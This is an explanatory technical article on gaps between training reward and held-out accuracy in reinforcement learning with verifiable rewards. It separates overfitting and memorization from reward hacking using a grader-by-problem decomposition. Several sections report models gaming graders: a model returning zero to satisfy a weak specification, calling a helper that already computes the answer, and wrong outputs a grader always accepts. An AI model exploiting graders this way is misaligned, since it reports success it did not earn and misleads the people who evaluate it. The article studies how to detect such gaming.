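# Reward exploitation and overfitting as explanations for a gap between training reward and held-out accuracy

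## Training reward and held-out accuracy

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. During training, developers track the training reward, which is the average score of the model's attempts on the training problems, and held-out accuracy, which is the share of problems kept out of training that the model solves. Both usually rise at first, but the training reward often keeps rising after held-out accuracy has stalled or begun to fall.

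*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a run of this kind. Tan trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each task consisted of an English description, a formal specification and an empty method for the model to fill in. The verifier then tried to prove that the code met the specification. Tan used 618 tasks for training and held out 265 as a validation set to monitor the run.

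| Step | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not reported | 0.022 |
| 430 (best validation) | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| 500 (end) | 0.752 | 0.539 |

Tan read the divergence after step 430 as a sign of overfitting. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) instead treats a very similar pattern, with average reward rising while performance on the intended task declines, as the signature of reward hacking. In reward hacking, the model earns reward for wrong outputs that the checker accepts. Tan found such outputs too. One specification required only that the result be nonnegative, and the model's program returned zero. Another contained a helper function that already computed the answer, so the model called it. But these examples came from the validation tasks, where they also earned reward. A trick that works equally well on training and validation tasks raises both curves, so it casts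 doubt on the 0.581 but doesn't explain the final gap of 0.21.

A gap between training reward and held-out accuracy has four possible explanations. The model may have memorized the training problems, so its improvement on them does not carry over to new problems of the same kind. It may have learned a narrow fit, a real skill that carries over to new problems of the training kind but not to other kinds. Training may have increased its use of a grader exploit, a way of producing wrong outputs that the grader accepts. Or the model may have reached a capacity limit, a bound on which problems it can solve correctly regardless of reward.

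### One step of training

Tan used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem in a batch the model samples a group of complete outputs, called rollouts. The training grader, which papers often call the verifier, gives each rollout a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each of the $G$ rollouts in the group:

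$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A rollout whose reward is above its group's average has a positive advantage, and the update raises the probability of every token in it. A negative advantage lowers those probabilities. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one step; in Tan's run, the range was 0.8 to 1.28 times the old probability. *DeepSeekMath* also penalizes drift from a reference model, but Tan switched that penalty off.

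In a group of eight rollouts where two are correct and earn 1 and six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem at that step. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards as $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability that the model solves the problem. The standard deviation is largest at $p = 1/2$ and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 1.

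The formula divides by the spread of the rewards, so their absolute size does not affect the advantage. Tan's grader gave 1.0 to a program that verified and 0.1 to one that compiled without verifying. If none of eight programs verifies and three compile, the mean is 0.0375, the standard deviation is 0.048, and each program that compiles gets an advantage of +1.29. By comparison, a fully verified program gets only +1.00 in a group where four of eight verify and the rest get no reward. A small bonus can therefore steer training strongly on problems the model cannot yet solve. The formula also does not include correctness, so a wrong output that the grader accepts gets the same advantage as a right one.

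### pass@1 and pass@k

The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's rollouts that a given grader accepts. Averaged over problems, it estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The related measure pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing $n \geq k$ samples per problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and averaging this quantity over problems:

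$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With two correct samples out of eight, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The score depends heavily on $k$. Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Comparing scores at different values of $k$ can therefore create an apparent improvement or gap where none exists. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) criticizes papers that give the trained model more attempts than the base model, and reports that several prominent gains shrink or disappear once the budgets match.

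Tan's run used eight rollouts per task in training and one in validation, but this difference does not bias the comparison. The training reward is the average of the eight rollouts rather than the best of them, so both numbers have the same expected value for a given task and differ only in how noisy they are.

### Gaps that come from measurement

Other differences in procedure do shift the numbers, and they need checking before anyone looks for a failure of learning.

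Answer extraction is probably the least visible factor. Before a mathematics or multiple-choice problem can be graded, a program called an extractor has to find the final answer in the model's text. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared released base models with their RLVR-trained successors, scoring the same outputs with different extractors. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, the gain from training was 30.6 points with an extractor that accepted only answers inside a LaTeX box, but 9.8 points with one that also accepted answers stated in a sentence. Across four such pairs of models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, 82% of the reported gain came from a change in where the model wrote its answer. The effect was close to zero on free-form mathematics for the two extractors that read only the box, because both models already boxed nearly every answer there. It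 was also almost absent in a larger pair of 32-billion-parameter models.

In Lyu's case, the extractor made the trained model look better than it was on unfamiliar material, which would hide a gap. An evaluation that requires a different format from the one rewarded in training would instead create a gap. Running a single extractor over saved training and held-out outputs is an easy way to check for these problems, though that extractor can also make mistakes.

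*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) compares extraction and decoding methods in one experiment. OLMo-2-7B, an open model, answered 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems before and after training. Its initial score was 65.6% under strict extraction and 81.4% under lenient extraction. After training, both methods gave 85% to 86% in each of three runs, so the measured gain was about 20 points with strict extraction and about 4 with lenient. These scores came from sampling at temperature 0.6, which sometimes picks a less probable next token. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable one, the scores moved by less than two points.

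Decoding settings can also affect the comparison between training reward and held-out accuracy. Training has to sample, since eight identical rollouts would all have zero advantage, while many evaluations decode greedily. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no common standard for temperature, output length or software among published evaluations of reasoning models. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, measured with plain greedy decoding, rose from 0.100 to 0.267 after training. With the model's "thinking" mode on, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering, the score fell from 0.458 to 0.222. The competition has only 30 problems, so the greedy gain amounts to five of them, but a reversal that large justifies scoring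 training and held-out problems again under identical settings.

Length limits also affect scores, because an output that hits the token cap before stating its answer normally counts as wrong, even if the model was on its way to the right one. In Verma's first run on an arithmetic puzzle, a cap of 256 tokens cut off every rollout, while a cap of 1,024 cut off about 3%. Gaps arise when evaluation uses a shorter cap than training, or when the held-out problems need longer solutions. Some training recipes also subtract a penalty for overlong outputs, which lowers the training reward but not the accuracy. Counting the outputs that reach the cap in each set shows whether length limits matter, and a rerun with a longer cap shows how much. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, raised the cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens when evaluating a small model on 1,023 mathematics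 problems, and the truncated share fell from 9.6% to 3.2%.

Bonuses also complicate the comparison, because a reward that includes them does not measure accuracy alone. Verma describes runs in which the reward for correct formatting climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. Tan's reward includes a bonus of 0.1 for code that compiles. If every program that failed to verify at step 430 still compiled, the verified share was (0.581 − 0.1)/0.9, or 53.4%; if none of them compiled, it was 58.1%. The same calculation for step 500 gives 48.8% to 53.9%. These ranges overlap, so the share of validation programs that verified may not have fallen; logging it separately would have settled this. For the training tasks the range is 72.4% to 75.2%, which leaves a gap of at least 18 points in verified programs. The bonus might therefore account for the late dip in validation reward, but not for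 the gap.

Filtering by difficulty changes which problems the training average covers. Tan's recipe follows DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that discards any group whose rollouts all earned the same reward. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, all eight rollouts in a group earn the same reward about two times in three, and the average pass rate in the remaining groups is only 85%. For a problem it solves 5% of the time, the remaining groups average 15%. If the log counts only these groups, the training reward is too low on easy problems and too high on hard ones. The mix of problems in the remaining groups also shifts as the model improves, so Chakma and colleagues did not treat the final training reward as a measure of progress.

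Applying the same filter to the held-out problems is a poor remedy. Chakma and colleagues found that when they selected hard problems using 8 to 16 rollouts per problem, repeated selections had an agreement of only 0.63 to 0.73. They projected that reaching 0.90 would take 242 rollouts per problem. It is safer to draw a random sample of the training problems before any filtering and score the saved model on it exactly as on the held-out set.

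### How much a small validation set can show

Even with identical procedures, a few hundred problems give a rough reading. For a score $p$ on $n$ problems with one attempt each, the standard error is at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Tan's best validation score gives

$$\sqrt{0.581 \times 0.419 / 265} \approx 0.030$$

and the final score of 0.539 gives 0.031. Treating the two as independent, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{0.030^2 + 0.031^2}$, or about 0.043. The observed fall was 0.042, roughly one standard error, and a 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.04. Because both checkpoints faced the same 265 tasks, a comparison task by task would probably be tighter, but it needs the individual results.

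The 0.581 figure is also subject to a selection effect. Tan evaluated every five steps, so it is the highest of about a hundred noisy readings and probably overstates the model's accuracy. Later readings would probably be lower even if the model had stopped changing. Verma had the same problem with a search agent that scored 66.7% on about 36 questions and 55.6% on 500. Sampling each validation task several times at the two checkpoints, with fresh samples for the one picked as best, would largely address both problems. It would not show whether a second training run behaves the same way. For that, Verma recommends repeated runs, and estimates that with a run-to-run standard deviation of 5 points, confirming a 5-point difference takes 16 runs on each side.

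The gap at step 500 is larger than the dip, but the training figure is noisy too. If 0.752 is the average for a single step, it comes from 16 tasks with eight rollouts each. Rollouts on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the standard error is between 0.04, if every task were equally hard, and 0.11, if the rollouts on each task all succeeded or all failed. The gap of 0.21 is therefore anywhere from about two to more than four standard errors. Averaging the training reward over the 38 or so steps of a full pass through the training tasks would reduce this uncertainty considerably without new rollouts, although it would mix scores from slightly different versions of the model.

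## Splitting the gap by problem and by grader

Tan scored training and validation tasks with the same verifier, so the gap of 0.21 at the end of that run comes only from the change of problems. Many comparisons also change the grader. A developer may train against a quick checker and then report accuracy on a benchmark with stricter tests, so the difference between the two scores combines the effects of changing the problems and changing the grader. Four scores are enough to separate these effects. They also help distinguish "overfitting" from "reward hacking", terms that researchers apply to the same pair of curves.

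### Definitions

Textbooks define overfitting by comparing two models. Riddle (1999), in lecture notes on decision trees, writes that a hypothesis $h$ overfits the training data if some alternative $h'$ makes more errors than $h$ on the training examples but fewer over the entire distribution of cases. With scores in place of errors, the condition is

$$s_{\text{train}}(h) > s_{\text{train}}(h') \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{all}}(h) < s_{\text{all}}(h')$$

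In a training run, the obvious alternative is an earlier checkpoint.

Reward hacking has a formal definition of the same shape. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ (here, two versions of the model) such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

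where $J_1$ is the average reward under the proxy used for training and $J_2$ is the average under the true reward. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress on the proxy but is a loss in truth. Overfitting compares two sets of cases under one scoring rule, whereas hackability compares two scoring rules on the same cases. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

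Hackability is a property of a pair of reward functions, so it does not say whether a particular training run went wrong. It is also nearly universal. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions avoid it only if they rank every policy alike or one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) objects that this is too restrictive and that a definition needs a threshold for the true reward. Its threshold is the performance of a reference policy, which in RLVR would naturally be the model before training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the condition as

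$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In words, the policy that maximizes the proxy reward $\tilde r$ earns less true reward $r$ than the reference policy. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. This second condition excludes degenerate cases, such as training on the negative of the true reward, where a bad result is expected.

Work on RLVR usually applies the term "reward hacking" to a training run. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines it as a policy raising the reward it is trained on while the true objective falls, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses the term the same way.

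Over-optimization is the older term for the same pattern in models trained on human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use it for optimizing a learned reward model so far that the true objective suffers. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of outputs, then trained the language model against a proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

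All of these definitions require some true score to fall, but a gap between training reward and held-out accuracy can widen considerably before that happens.

### The four-cell table

Suppose a model attempts a sample of training problems and a sample of held-out problems, and both the training grader and the reference grader score every output. The table below gives invented scores from before and after training, with the differences in the last column and last row.

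| | Training grader | Reference grader | Difference between graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 0.50 → 0.90 | 0.45 → 0.70 | 0.05 → 0.20 |
| Held-out problems | 0.47 → 0.76 | 0.42 → 0.55 | 0.05 → 0.21 |
| Difference between problems | 0.03 → 0.14 | 0.03 → 0.15 | |

The full gap is the difference between the score on training problems under the training grader and the score on held-out problems under the reference grader. It grows by 0.27, from 0.08 to 0.35.

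Let $s(\text{train}, T)$ be the score on training problems under the training grader, $s(\text{held}, R)$ the score on held-out problems under the reference grader, and so on. Adding and subtracting $s(\text{train}, R)$ splits the gap in two:

$$s(\text{train},T) - s(\text{held},R) = \underbrace{s(\text{train},T) - s(\text{train},R)}_{\text{grader part}} + \underbrace{s(\text{train},R) - s(\text{held},R)}_{\text{problem part}}$$

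This route changes the grader first, on the training problems, and then changes the problems. In the example the grader part grows by 0.15 and the problem part by 0.12. Adding and subtracting $s(\text{held}, T)$ instead changes the problems first:

$$s(\text{train},T) - s(\text{held},R) = \underbrace{s(\text{train},T) - s(\text{held},T)}_{\text{problem part}} + \underbrace{s(\text{held},T) - s(\text{held},R)}_{\text{grader part}}$$

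Now the grader part grows by 0.16 and the problem part by 0.11. The total is still 0.27. The two answers differ by the interaction term

$$I = s(\text{train},T) - s(\text{train},R) - s(\text{held},T) + s(\text{held},R)$$

which goes from 0 to −0.01. The interaction is the difference between the grader part on training problems and the grader part on held-out problems. It is positive when the training grader is more generous, relative to the reference grader, on the problems the model trained on. It can turn negative if the model solves most of its training problems properly and falls back on an exploit more often when a problem is new.

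An interaction of 0.01 is too small to matter, but interactions can be large in other cases. Suppose the training grader's answer key is wrong for 10% of training problems and 10% of held-out problems. The model initially answers 60% of problems correctly. During training it memorizes the key's wrong answers to training problems, and nothing else changes.

| | Training grader | Reference grader |
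|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 0.54 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.54 |
| Held-out problems | 0.54 → 0.54 | 0.60 → 0.60 |

The gap widens by 0.10. If the problems change first, the problem part accounts for the whole increase, because scores on held-out problems did not change under either grader. If the grader changes first, the grader part grows by 0.16 and the problem part shrinks by 0.06. Both calculations are correct. The model memorized outputs that only a faulty grader would accept, so the growth depended on both the particular problems and the particular grader. Averaging the two orders gives 0.08 for the grader part and 0.02 for the problem part, but these averages don't show that dependence, so it is better to report all four scores.

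The parts also differ in precision. Both graders score the same outputs, so only the outputs they disagree on add noise to the grader part. With 500 held-out problems and one attempt at each, the final grader part of 0.21 in the first example has a standard error of about 0.018, provided every disagreement goes the same way. The final problem part of 0.15 compares two separate samples and has a standard error of about 0.030 with 500 problems in each. The interaction of −0.01 has a standard error of about 0.026, so it is indistinguishable from zero.

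Every score in the first example rose, so going from its first checkpoint to its last involves neither overfitting nor reward hacking in the strict sense. An intermediate checkpoint could change that. Suppose that halfway through training, the model scored 0.80 on training problems under the training grader and 0.66 under the reference grader, and 0.74 and 0.60 on held-out problems. From there to the end, held-out accuracy under the reference grader falls from 0.60 to 0.55. The reference grader's score on training problems rises from 0.66 to 0.70, so the final model is overfitted. The training grader's score on held-out problems rises from 0.74 to 0.76, so this is also reward hacking. Because the same fall meets both definitions, we can't use the labels to divide it between the two. We can still use the scores to split the change in the gap, which widens by 0.15 over this stretch, of which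 0.06 or 0.07 is the grader part.

### Subtracting the scores before training

The final gap of 0.35 in the first example overstates the effect of training, because 0.08 of it existed before training. Slightly easier training problems account for 0.03, and wrong outputs from the untrained model that the training grader accepted account for 0.05. Gao and colleagues made the same correction for the starting point by shifting each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero. They needed to do this because a learned reward model's scores have no natural zero point. The step is easy to forget with pass rates because they already have one.

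Subtraction can mislead when the training grader rejects some correct outputs as well as accepting some wrong ones. The grader part equals the share of outputs that are false positives minus the share that are correct but rejected, so it grows when false positives rise or wrongful rejections fall. In the extraction experiment with OLMo-2-7B described earlier, the strict score started about 16 points below the lenient one, and training closed the difference. If the strict extractor had been the training grader and the lenient one the reference, the grader part would have risen from −16 points to about zero. The model had only learned to put its answers where the strict extractor could find them, but the change would have looked like a 16-point rise in exploitation. Counting false positives and wrongful rejections separately avoids this mistake.

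Subtracting also removes only the difference in difficulty that was visible at the start. An untrained model may fail nearly every problem in two sets, yet improve much faster on one than the other during training. If accuracy goes from 0.02 to 0.60 on easier training problems and from 0.01 to 0.30 on harder held-out ones, the problem part grows by 0.29 without any memorization. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) addressed a similar ambiguity in image classifiers, whose accuracy dropped on a newly collected test set. The drop could have come from years of tuning models to the old test set or from differences between the old and new images. The paper found no clear way to separate these causes for a single model, so it compared many. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set but did relatively better on the new one, so the paper attributed most of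 the drop to the images. In RLVR, a developer can avoid much of this trouble by splitting one pool of problems at random before training, so that the two sets differ in difficulty only by chance.

### What an ordinary validation curve misses

Most validation curves plot the training grader's scores on held-out problems. In the first example, this curve climbs from 0.47 to 0.76, a gain of 0.29. Accuracy under the reference grader improves by only 0.13, so the grader part accounts for more than half of the apparent gain. A developer who plots the training reward beside this curve sees the difference between them grow by 0.11, probably concludes that the model has overfitted a little, and keeps the last checkpoint because it has the highest validation score.

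The extreme case is an exploit that works on every problem. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems in both the training and validation sets and finds an output that the grader always accepts. If it produces that output whenever it would otherwise fail, the training reward and the validation score both reach 1.0 and the gap is zero, but true accuracy is still 60%. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, call a wrong answer "universal" if the grader accepts it on every prompt and "idiosyncratic" if the grader accepts it on only one. A universal wrong answer can't be detected from the gap between the training and validation curves. Real runs can show a partial version of this effect. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a weak training grader's score kept rising on held-out prompts after a stronger panel's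 score had levelled off.

Even careful analysis of the training logs cannot show whether the grader accepts wrong outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves this by comparing two possible cases for the same run, one in which every output the grader accepts is correct and one in which some are wrong. The grader gives identical rewards in both cases, so the model receives identical updates, and the outputs, labels and gradients follow the same distribution. Any alarm computed from that record must therefore go off equally often whether or not there are false positives. The same is true of alarms based on held-out scores from the training grader, because those scores also depend only on what it accepts. The proof assumes that the grader never rejects a correct output and that the record contains no outside information about correctness. A reference grader or a person who checks the answers supplies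 that information.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes experiments in which a model with 4 billion parameters was trained against deliberately weakened checkers, while an exact checker scored every rollout without affecting the reward. The exact scores made the grader's part of the gap on training problems visible at each step, so it didn't have to be inferred from a later benchmark.

With both graders in place, it becomes clear how much exploitation the strict definition tolerates. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that the training grader accepts and $q$ the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the grader never rejects a correct output, accuracy is $p(1-q)$. On the training problems in the first example, $p$ goes from 0.50 to 0.90 and $q$ from 10% to 22%. The wrong share has more than doubled, yet accuracy has risen from 0.45 to 0.70, because the grader accepts so many more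 outputs overall. For accuracy to end below 0.45 at the same acceptance rate, more than half of the accepted outputs would have to be wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* expresses the condition in terms of rates of change. Reward rises while accuracy falls between some two points of a run if and only if, at some moment,

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

The left side is the accuracy lost as accepted outputs shift toward wrong ones, and the right side is the accuracy gained from higher acceptance. As long as the left side is smaller, a grader exploit can spread while the run's accuracy is still rising.

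### What the split leaves open

The problem part shows that the model does better on its training problems than on the held-out ones under the same grader, but not why. In the first example, accuracy under the reference grader rises by 0.25 on training problems and by 0.13 on held-out problems, and at least three different histories fit those numbers exactly.

In one history, the model gains a general skill that adds 0.13 on any problem and memorizes the answers to a further 12% of the training problems. In another, it learns a narrow fit that adds 0.25 on problems of the training kind and nothing elsewhere, and it memorizes no answers. If 52% of the held-out problems are of the training kind, held-out accuracy rises by 0.13. In the last history, the model reaches a capacity limit. It ends up solving every problem it is able to, which is 70% of the training problems and 55% of the held-out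 ones, because a larger share of the held-out problems are too hard for it. All four cells have the same values in each history.

If the training and held-out problems come from a random split of one pool, they are of the same kind and, apart from chance, of the same difficulty, so a large problem part points to memorization. But a narrow fit doesn't show up in the table under this split, because the skill works on both sets and raises all four scores. The weakness appears only when someone tests the model on a different kind of problem. A capacity limit can likewise keep both reference scores flat without creating a difference between them. If the training reward keeps rising during such a plateau, the cause must be either memorization or outputs that the training grader wrongly accepts.

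### The dispute over terms

The disagreement over words comes from Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Training problems and training graders are both measures that become targets, so the law could apply to one part of the gap or to all of it.

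Nathan Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), distinguishes overfitting from over-optimization. In overfitting, training accuracy improves while held-out accuracy gets worse, but both measure the same task on different data. Over-optimization occurs when the model does get better at the proxy, but the proxy differs from the goal. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* adds that the proxy score improves on the validation set too, so an ordinary validation curve doesn't reveal the problem.

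This usage fits the table well. Overfitting shows up as a difference between rows and over-optimization as a difference between columns, so most of the widening in the first example, 0.15 or 0.16 out of 0.27, would count as over-optimization. Lambert describes both as ending in a decline, so strictly the example shows only their early stages. The faulty answer key is harder to classify, because a model that memorizes wrong keyed answers is overfitting and over-optimizing at the same time.

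His contrast between a failure to generalize and a failure of measurement is also less sharp than it sounds, because a grader can itself generalize badly. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward models trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization, so part of the measurement error came from the proxy's limited training data. Similarly, a program that passes every supplied test but fails on other inputs has, in a sense, overfitted a small sample of inputs. The table puts this failure in the grader part because adding tests changes the grader but not the problem. This convention is based on which component an experimenter replaces and doesn't establish what caused the error.

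Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, takes the broader view in an essay where he treats overfitting as an example of Goodhart's law. He points out that ordinary machine learning already trains on a proxy dataset with a proxy objective. In his usage, overfitting begins when the proxy keeps improving after the goal has stopped improving. Under what he calls the strong version of Goodhart's law, the goal will get worse if the proxy is optimized effectively enough.

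In the table, his comparison is the full diagonal, so all 0.27 of the widening counts as one effect. The strong version has not occurred, because held-out accuracy under the reference grader is still higher than before training. The broad usage makes sense for deciding when to stop training, since that decision depends on this accuracy whichever part of the gap is growing. It is less useful for choosing a repair, because fresh training problems can reduce memorization but leave a shared exploit intact, while a stricter grader does roughly the opposite. Early stopping, which the essay recommends, works only if the curve that triggers it comes from a grader without the exploited flaw.

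The distinction between a goal that lags and a goal that declines has some theory behind it. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the true score plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, selecting outputs for a higher proxy score raises the expected true score by a fixed fraction of the increase:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

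When the noise varies as much as the true score, half of each gain in the measured score is real. The shortfall grows steadily, but the true score never falls. Gao and colleagues did see it fall, and concluded that simple noise of this kind could not be the whole explanation. Growth in the grader part of the gap is therefore weaker evidence of a systematic exploit than a falling reference score.

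Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, use "reward hacking" for any run in which the held-out objective fails to follow the training reward. They model GRPO training as a damped oscillator and fit each reward curve with

$$R(t) = R_\infty - (R_\infty - R_0)(1 + \omega t)e^{-\omega t}$$

where $R_0$ is the starting reward, $R_\infty$ the plateau and $\omega$ the speed. From the fit they compute progress, $(R(t) - R_0)/(R_\infty - R_0)$, which is the fraction of the climb completed so far. If held-out progress trails training progress, they read the difference as a hacking deficit. They also estimate how fast each curve approaches its own plateau within a moving window, and divide the held-out rate by the training rate. A ratio near 1 counts as healthy and a ratio near 0 as the signature of hacking.

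Three models were trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The ratio stayed below 1 throughout training for Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, which used four rollouts per group. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which used 16, the ratio was about 1 for the middle 80% of training.

The reward came from comparing the model's final answer with the answer key, on both training and held-out problems. Both curves therefore belong to the training-grader column, and the lag between them is a problem part. Lambert would call it overfitting. A grader exploit that works only on the training problems could contribute to the lag, but one can't be detected without a second grader. Larger groups also narrowed the lag, although group size doesn't affect which wrong answers the grader accepts. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the improvement to less noisy gradients.

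Dividing by each curve's own climb can also hide a growing gap. Suppose the two training-grader curves in the first example rise at the same pace, toward plateaus of 0.90 and 0.76. Halfway up, the training reward is 0.70 and the held-out score is 0.615, and both have made 50% progress. The ratio is 1 throughout, so the run counts as healthy, although the distance between the curves grows by 0.11 and the grader part on held-out problems grows by 0.16. Conversely, a run whose held-out score climbs slowly but eventually catches up would look like hacking for most of its length. The method also depends on a good estimate of the held-out plateau. For groups of four, where Ghosh and colleagues report the hacking signature, the fits to held-out reward had an $R^2$ of only about 0.55 to 0.69, which they attribute to evaluating the model once every 100 steps.

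## Memorizing the training problems

Memorization is the most likely cause of a large problem part after a random split. A model trained on written solutions can memorize the answers because the text contains them. In RLVR, only the grader has access to the answer key, and the model receives only a score for what it wrote. Training on these scores can still make the model memorize particular answers, mostly on problems it already solves occasionally.

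### How a score can teach an answer

Suppose the answer key gives 42 for some problem, and one rollout in a group of eight ends in 42. Under the GRPO formula, that rollout has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven have −0.38 each, so the update makes a final "42" more likely. After enough repetitions, the model may always answer 42 to this problem, even if its reasoning does not lead there, because the reward depends only on the answer. If none of the eight rollouts ends in 42, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them, so it can learn only answers that it already samples.

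Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, show both cases with a single problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open mathematics model, on a question about wind pressure on a sail. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7, but the dataset's answer key listed 12.8. Before training, 57.8% of the model's outputs gave 12.7, 6.3% gave 12.8, and the rest gave other values, including 4. They then changed which answer earned the reward and scored each trained model on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. The untrained model scored 36.0% on it.

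| Rewarded answer | Training accuracy saturated | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| 12.7 (correct) | yes | 73.4% |
| 12.8 (the dataset's key) | yes | 74.8% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model can guess it) | yes | 57.0% |
| 929725 (wrong, and the model cannot guess it) | no | 64.4% |

The model learned to answer 4, and its score on other problems ended about 17 points below the runs with a correct or nearly correct key. It never learned to answer 929725, but its score still rose with that label because the training objective also included an entropy bonus, which favours varied outputs. Training on the entropy bonus alone, with no reward, gave 63.4%. A wrong answer thus did damage when the model could learn it, and otherwise worked about as well as no reward. Wang and colleagues report the best checkpoint on each benchmark, so small differences in the table mean little, but a 17-point difference is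 hard to explain that way.

### How much information a reward carries

If a problem has pass rate $p$, one yes-or-no reward carries at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. The maximum is 1 bit at $p = 1/2$. At a pass rate of 1/8 it is 0.54 bits, and at 1/1000 it is 0.011. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, put the useful signal from $k$ rollouts on one problem at $k$ times this amount, so eight rollouts at a pass rate of 1/8 supply at most 4.3 bits.

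Whether that is a lot depends on the answer. Identifying an answer that the model already gives one time in eight takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, which a visit or two could supply. Identifying one of a thousand equally likely integers takes about 10 bits. At a pass rate of 1/1000, eight rollouts provide a total of 0.09 bits and include a success only 0.8% of the time, so the model would need about 125 visits on average to earn its first reward. Supervised training on the written answer would supply the integer on the first visit. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports 60 small training runs on a task of this kind, in which the model had to memorize a random value between 1 and $N$. The results matched the prediction that the number of attempts needed grows with $N$ under a yes-or-no reward and stays constant under supervision.

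The contrast is greater for whole solutions. Supervised training computes a loss on every token of a written solution, so the model gets a signal even from accidents of phrasing, whereas RLVR gives a single score to the entire rollout. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of how small a trained update can be, estimates the total information from rewards in a run on MATH, a collection of competition problems. About 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each provide at most 320,000 bits, assuming one bit per reward.

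That total comes to 32 bits per problem, enough to single out one integer among four billion, though it is small for a model with billions of parameters. The limit rules out learning a thousand-token solution word for word from the rewards, but it leaves room for learning 10,000 short final answers. Pass rates far from one half lower the total, and most of the information presumably goes into general improvement, but an upper limit of this size cannot establish whether a run memorized its training problems.

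Training very few parameters limits how much a model can memorize. Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters in a model with 7 billion, an update of 26 bytes, or 208 bits. After GRPO on GSM8K, the model scored 91% on held-out problems, up from 76% before training. The training set has 7,500 problems, and 208 bits could not hold the answers to more than a few dozen of them, so nearly all of the gain must come from something the problems share. Supervised training with the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how much irrelevant detail the update has to absorb. Fresh rollouts vary at random in ways unrelated to reward, and that variation cancels out over many samples, but a model trained on a fixed written solution can't tell which of its features matter.

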